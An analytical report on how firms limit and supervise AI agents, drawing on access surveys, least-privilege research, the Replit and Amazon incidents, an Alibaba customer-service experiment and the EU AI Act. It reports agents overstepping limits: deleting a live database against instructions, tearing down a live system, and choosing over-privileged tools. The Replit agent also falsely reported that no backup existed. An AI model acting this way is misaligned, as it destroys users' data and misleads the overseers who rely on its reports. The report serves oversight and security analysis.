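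These settings were chosen by individual users, some of whom were working on their own projects, and don't represent firms' policies. An administrator can override them. Garner Health, for example, used managed settings to make the automated reviewer the default for all 550 of its employees, so it no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands.

The figures also date from before the reviewer became the default. The reviewer ignores the broadest allow rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a firm turns the reviewer off, its employees' old rules may therefore take effect again.

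### What firms report about their agents' access

Most of the evidence on firms comes from surveys that access-management companies paid for. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, according to Business Wire. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, sponsored the survey.

Baron (2026) reports in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, though most of these agreed only "somewhat". Respondents were only agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so the result measures their opinions rather than agents' actual permissions. In addition, 57% were at least moderately confident that their own agents had clear identities and suitably limited access. If everyone answered both questions,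 at least 31% held both views.

When asked what identity an agent uses to perform an action, 52% of respondents named an application's identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could give several answers. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that most organizations base an agent's access on either preset automation logic or the permissions of whoever made the request, while a minority base it on the agent's own permissions.

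An agent that borrows a person's account gets all of that account's rights. If it uses a finance manager's account to prepare a report, it may also be able to approve payments, and the payment log will show the manager's name. In the full results behind Baron's summary, 68% of organizations couldn't tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly", and 69% said they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. These results are less alarming than the summary's statement that 68% can't clearly tell the two apart.

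Only 22% applied their access rules to agents very consistently, and another 32% mostly did. A third didn't know how often anyone replaced the credentials their agents used.

Other surveys had similar findings. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of the more than 300 security executives surveyed could say with confidence what their agents can access. Çıtak (2026) reports on a Saviynt survey in *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the identity company Strata, found widespread reliance on credentials that stay the same for long periods. Okta and Saviynt also sell identity software, so all four companies behind these surveys gain if firms worry about agents' access. The surveys' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent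 surveys would be.

Direct counts of permissions make the general result more believable, although they mostly concern systems without agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. It also cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Firms were granting too much access before they had agents, so the surveys don't show that agents caused the problem.

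Agents could make the same excess permissions more dangerous, though. Unused permissions tend to survive because the people who hold them never use them. An accountant who could delete the ledger has no reason to try, but an agent might try it to clear a failed import. In tests that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this behavior, including cases where an agent switches to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. Its tests used simulated tools and tasks that any of several tools could complete, so the rates at real firms could be quite different.

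### Giving an agent only what the task needs

Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for granting only the access a job requires. This is hard to apply to agents because firms can't fully predict the steps of the work they give them. If an agent might need shipping records to settle a complaint, a firm may be tempted to give it access to every database from the start.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which a firm can set limits on an agent. If an agent handles refunds, for example, the firm can leave out the tool for deleting customers and make the refund tool available only after the agent has found the order. It can restrict each refund to that order and to a maximum of $500, and hide the card number when the agent looks up the order. If the agent asks a second agent to check the delivery date, the second agent doesn't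 need to be able to issue refunds.

The firm still has to find out what the task needs. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed one permission at a time and reran the same task. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. They built the method to find malicious instructions in rules files. It flagged all 314 malicious files and only 3 of 85 harmless ones, and cost an average of 22 cents per file.

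A firm could use the same idea to reduce an agent's access, but the results would hold only for the tasks the firm tested. A refund agent might handle a hundred ordinary cases without the shipping records and then need them for the next one. The method also depends on good tests, which many firms don't have for work outside software.

Another approach is to train the model to use less access. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that this training cut a small model's errors involving excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. The result comes from a training run that Tu and Tu selected, and they say the method doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes. It helps most when the firm has granted the agent too much access, because the agent is less likely to use what it shouldn't have.

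Researchers haven't agreed on how to compare these methods. *Authorization Architectures* argues that tests should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The Claude Code figures suggest that these additional measures matter because people will probably replace a limit with a broad rule if it keeps stopping legitimate work.

### Whether firms tighten limits after damage

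The view that firms tightly restrict agents' access assumes that errors cost firms money. If they do, firms should narrow an agent's access after it does harm. Replit, which sells an agent that builds apps, is the clearest case. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, during a 12-day experiment. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Lemkin had given the agent clear instructions.

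Replit was using one database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent that could change test data could also change real data. The damage was smaller than it first seemed because the app was a demonstration and a backup existed, although the agent had reported that there was none. Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically, NDTV reported. Changes would stay in the development database until a developer moved them to the live one by hand. This reduced the damage the agent could do, even if it ignored instructions.

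The change also seems to have lasted. A year later, Replit still gave each published app its own live database. Its current system does this automatically if the development database contains data, but users with an older type of database have to turn it on when they publish.

Amazon's case is harder to judge because the company disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, an incident interrupted Cost Explorer, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter often critical of the company, says that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had torn down and replaced part of a live system. An Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change.

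Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation. But the two accounts are compatible, and Amazon's still describes a permissions failure. The Stack reports that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents.

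In March 2026, outages on Amazon's shopping site led to a second dispute. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story, quoted an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and mentioned new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

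Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki, and Amazon says its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Fortune adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the staff meeting to discuss it.

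Amazon's statement is good evidence that it added peer review after the December incident. The evidence for the senior sign-off rule is a leaked account that Amazon denies, so the rule shouldn't count as an established example of a firm tightening control over AI.

Canadian Occupational Safety also reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The reset would have ended in the summer, so reports from March can't show whether the stricter checks continued afterwards.

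Replit's change had a better chance of lasting because it is built into the product. The databases stay separate without anyone having to stay alert, and users would have to do extra work to restore the old arrangement. Peer review takes someone's time on every request, so it faces the same pressure that leads people to approve prompts without reading them, and it could become a formality even while it remains mandatory.

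Two well-known companies can't show what most firms do, especially since both sell coding agents and faced questions from journalists. A firm whose agent deletes a few hundred records may just restore them and leave the agent's permissions unchanged. Finding out how often that happens would require tracking agents' access at many firms before and after an incident, but the surveys mostly describe access at one point in time.

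Firms could also put end dates on exceptions to their permission limits, so that tightening doesn't depend on an accident. The reported Amazon reset put an end date on the stricter checks instead. If an engineer needs an agent to have write access to the live billing system for a migration, that access can expire on Friday, and anyone who still needs it on Monday has to ask again.

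## Whether evidence from programmers holds for other firms

Most of the evidence on approval prompts, permissions and review comes from programmers, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent tool calls in Anthropic's data. Claims handlers or payroll clerks may supervise agents differently, because their work is often harder to check than code.

### Why software is easier to supervise

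When an agent changes code, the programmer can run the tests and compare the new version with the old one line by line. If the change is wrong, the programmer can usually restore the earlier version within minutes. These checks miss many problems, including security flaws, but they take little effort, and most software teams used them before adopting agents.

In an invented insurance case, by contrast, a customer reports water damage under a kitchen floor, and the policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. An agent reads the policy, the photos and the plumber's report, then recommends refusing the claim because the staining looks old. There is no test to run, so to check the recommendation a claims handler has to study the same photos and know how water stains develop, which is most of the work of deciding the claim.

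The insurer also gets poor feedback on its mistakes. Customers may give up instead of appealing when it wrongly refuses a claim, and they won't complain when it wrongly pays one. The insurer can reverse a refusal later, but by then a family may have spent four months without a kitchen.

The cost of checking affects whether the agent is worth using at all. Let *d* be the cost of handling a case without the agent, *k* the cost of checking the agent's answer, and *a* the share of cases it gets right. If the checker catches every error and redoes those cases, and the agent itself costs almost nothing, then

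average cost per case = *k* + (1 − *a*) × *d*.

If people check all of an agent's work and redo what it gets wrong, the agent saves money only if the share it gets right is greater than the time to check a task divided by the time to do it by hand. If checking a code change takes a fifth as long as writing it, an agent that is right a quarter of the time saves money. If checking an insurance claim takes nine tenths as long as deciding it, the agent has to be right more than 90% of the time. An insurer whose agent is right 85% of the time can leave it unused, find a way to pick out the doubtful claims, or stop checking properly, which costs least until customers complain.

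Work outside software can be easier to check than programming. A clerk can compare an invoice with a purchase order in seconds, while a bad decision about how to structure a large program may take a year to show. Some tasks, such as bank transfers, are quick to check beforehand but can be very hard to reverse.

### How far agents have spread

Official surveys mostly measure the use of any kind of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, roughly 10% of those asked. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI. Only 10% of those users said they used it extensively,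 which is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses of that size used AI in 2025.

Surveys of executives find much higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. ONS thinks part of the gap exists because executives take a broad view of whether their firm uses any AI, while lower estimates are based on direct use by workers or departments. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

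In these figures, a firm where someone uses a chatbot to edit emails counts the same as a firm whose agent issues refunds. Three other surveys cover agents and separate trials from regular use.

| Survey | Firms using any AI | Firms trying out agents | Firms using agents regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, UK firms with five or more staff, early 2025 | 16% | About 0.2% | About 0.9% |
| Cambridge, financial firms, late 2025 to January 2026 | 81% | 29% | 23% |
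| McKinsey, firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% (all sizes) | 33% | 40% |
| McKinsey, smaller firms, May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% (all sizes) | 37% | 22% |

The first row comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's technology ministry. It found that 7% of AI users had agents, which the table converts to a share of all firms. Only 59 of the firms surveyed used agents, and few of the people interviewed in more depth knew the term "agentic AI", so the true figure could be quite different. The survey also dates from early 2025, a long time ago for this technology.

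The second row comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers 352 financial firms, more than half of them financial technology companies. The McKinsey figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which had 1,719 respondents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives think their competitors are ahead. Both surveys use the term "scaling" for the last column, but we can't tell from this what the agents may do or how many employees use them.

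A survey by Genpact, which sells AI and outsourcing services, found an even higher figure. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% said they used them broadly and consistently. I think the safest conclusion is that many large firms now run some agents in daily work, while most firms overall probably don't.

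Firms also use agents outside software teams. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey's finding that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Programmers can still account for nearly half of all tool calls if they use agents much more heavily than everyone else.

Few of these surveys cover supervision. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms using AI reported at least some human checking of its output, and 2% reported none. But the follow-up interviews found that firms usually left checking to whoever had used the AI, and only a few had a set procedure. One large manufacturing or energy business, which used ChatGPT to save time, thought no oversight was required. These answers cover AI in general, mostly tools that write text.

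Firms also can't supervise tools they don't know about. ONS found that 55% of workers in Great Britain used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses reported using it. Some of that use is unrelated to an employer, but some employees are probably using AI at work without any limits set by their firm.

### Social scientists as an in-between case

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers people who often write code but aren't software engineers. Of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than double the rate among tenured professors.

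The 20% figure is probably too high for social scientists as a whole, because Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to its paid product. But the question covered only agents used from the command line, so it missed people who used desktop apps.

Their code can be harder to check than a billing program. A programmer knows what an invoice should total, but an economist estimating the effect of a policy on wages doesn't know the answer in advance. If the agent drops the wrong 2,000 people from the data, the analysis still produces a table that looks normal. Anthropic didn't report how respondents checked their agents' work, or whether the quality of the research changed. The survey shows that agents had spread unevenly even among people with suitable work, but not whether these researchers supervise agents as programmers do.

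### A field experiment in customer service

The best evidence from outside software is an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's Taobao shopping site in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

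The agent took only standardized problems, which made up about 6% of chats. A designated worker could watch each of its chats and take over, and remained responsible for finishing it. Software also monitored the chats and called in the worker if the problem was beyond the agent's ability or the customer was getting frustrated.

Wang and colleagues compared 11,069 chats that the agent handled with similar ones that people handled from the start.

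| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points, but uncertain | Down 0.52 |
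| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

People took control of 65% of the agent's chats, and the software had prompted them to do so in about four fifths of those cases. This supports the view that control is changing form, because software detected most of the problems and people fixed them.

The repair worked well for technical problems but badly for unhappy customers. Workers who took over these customers' chats replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think the software handed over the chats too late, when the customer was already annoyed and the worker saw little chance of fixing the problem. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier and got better results.

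That explanation is plausible, but the comparison probably makes the late takeovers look worse than they were. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, worker and problem, but some customers arrive angry, and the researchers couldn't match on how angry a customer would have become with a person. Alibaba also randomized who supervised the agent, but not when they intervened. Workers chose which chats to take over early, and may have picked the ones they could save.

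Pay may have mattered too. Workers earned the same for one of these standardized chats whether the agent or a person handled it, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for the other chats. If the standardized chats carried no bonus, workers had little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming someone down. Pay wouldn't explain why they tried harder with technical problems, but a firm could change it.

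Supervising the agent didn't make the workers' other chats worse. Customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher than the control group's, and workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service got slightly faster with no clear change in quality.

Wang and colleagues discuss whether firms should therefore have specialist supervisors. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would deal with angry customers all day and could lose touch with ordinary service work. The experiment didn't test this arrangement.

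It also lasted only 17 days, used a 2024 agent, and involved gig workers handling fairly simple problems. Only 17% of chats received a rating. Most importantly for the question of control, Wang and colleagues measured satisfaction and repeat contacts, not whether the agent gave wrong information or approved refunds it shouldn't have.

### Where field studies are missing

There seems to be no comparable published experiment on agents that decide insurance claims, make payments, assess loans or do hospital administration. Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, for example, involved no real reviewers.

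Most of the evidence for these sectors comes from companies' own descriptions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. At the payments company Stripe, more than 1,300 code changes written by agents go into use each week after people review them. Both companies keep a person between the agent and the result, but these figures don't show how often that person finds a mistake. The same paper notes that each firm sets its own limits for its agents, which makes firms hard to compare.

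A bank could find out by planting errors in some of the drafts. It would also have to record who makes the final decision and what happens to that person if the loan goes bad, which the studies of programmers rarely cover.

Until someone does this work, only some of the findings about programmers are safe to apply elsewhere. People probably stop reading approval prompts in any job where nearly every request is harmless, because the habit doesn't depend on code. But correcting an agent's mistakes afterwards may not work as well for loans as it does for code, since a programmer can often see a mistake and undo it within minutes.

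### What holds controls in place from outside

Firms outside the software industry may keep a slow or expensive check, even when managers find it annoying, because somebody else insists on it. A customer can sue, an auditor can ask for the records behind a payment, and a professional body can discipline an accountant who signs false accounts.

Controls work only if it is clear who is responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. The most common answer from both firms and vendors was to decide case by case, which can leave responsibility unclear when an accident happens.

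In the US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's software for screening job applicants disproportionately rejected people based on age, race and disability. As *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) interprets the dispute, Workday argued that it only provided the software, while employers assumed that Workday was handling compliance. The case concerns a screening tool rather than an agent, but a firm that buys a claims agent could easily make the same assumption about its vendor.

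Auditors face a more basic problem when a firm doesn't know where it uses AI. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a US government review that found only five of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive data on each of their AI uses.

Professional rules could be stronger than company policy, because a doctor or accountant can lose the right to practise. But a professional who has to sign 80 agent-written reports a day might start signing without reading, as programmers approve prompts without reading them. There is little direct evidence on whether the risk of losing a licence prevents this.

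The EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal attempt to make human oversight work. Article 14 requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* also lists record-keeping and incident reporting among the Act's main obligations.

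These duties resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, and they go well beyond having a person click "approve". For most systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each output. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a firm could provide the training and the stop button and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes.

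None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and the rules for systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components apply from August 2, 2028. Another law firm, COBALT, explains that the duties were postponed because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready.

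The December 2027 date applies to AI used in recruitment and in assessing creditworthiness. AI used to handle the water-damage claim would probably not count as high-risk even then, because the Act's insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Most coding agents wouldn't count either.

The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a system that only prepares work for a person to finish can also fall outside the high-risk class. This gives firms a reason to keep a person at the end of the process and to exaggerate how much that person does. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so it should be of limited use in hiring and lending.

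Until December 2027, a firm that uses an agent to rank job applicants doesn't have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements on who oversees the agent. But EU data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and ordinary contract and discrimination law still applies.

### Whether other sectors will follow software

One forecast is that other sectors will use agents much as software firms do, but later. Large firms are moving quickly. In McKinsey's survey, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution* reports that the share of services firms using or piloting agents rose from 4.3% to 25% between August and November 2025, close to the 31% among technology firms. A rise that large in three months may partly reflect which firms answered the survey, and the figures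 include pilots.

Firms also copy each other. In a trial within a European Central Bank survey, firms that learned how much their competitors had invested in AI raised their own planned investment by nearly 2% (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). The effect was small, but about 80% of firms had underestimated how many of their peers used AI.

The rival forecast is that the cost of checking will keep other sectors behind. The insurer's calculation supports it, and so does Pan and colleagues' finding that firms often deploy agents internally first, where mistakes do less damage and people are available to supervise. McKinsey's figures by function are less helpful. Manufacturing is far behind, but that may be because much of the work is physical. Summaries of company documents can be hard to check, yet knowledge management is slightly ahead of software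 engineering, perhaps because a bad summary usually does little harm.

Even software firms may not steadily reduce human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents allowed some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow them within a year. In August, the share was 56%. The fall could easily come from a different mix of respondents, but it doesn't support the idea that human review is steadily disappearing.

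Better models weaken the argument that checking takes too long, because an agent that gets 95% of claims right would be worth using even if every check took nine tenths as long as the original work. To establish that accuracy first, the insurer could have experts decide 400 claims independently and compare their answers with the agent's. If they found 20 errors, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 7.5%. The audit would cost little per claim when spread over 50,000 routine claims a year, but the insurer would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model.

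I expect firms to use agents for routine work with many similar cases fairly soon, as they have in software, and for rare, high-stakes decisions much later. An insurer that checks an agent's work on 400 ordinary claims learns little about how it would handle a disputed house fire, and the insurer may see only a few of those a year.

Both forecasts assume firms won't use agents widely until they can check the agents' work. Some firms will probably go ahead anyway, particularly where the people harmed by mistakes can't easily tell that anything went wrong. If the insurer's agent wrongly refuses 300 claims and only 20 customers appeal, the insurer may believe its agent is working well.
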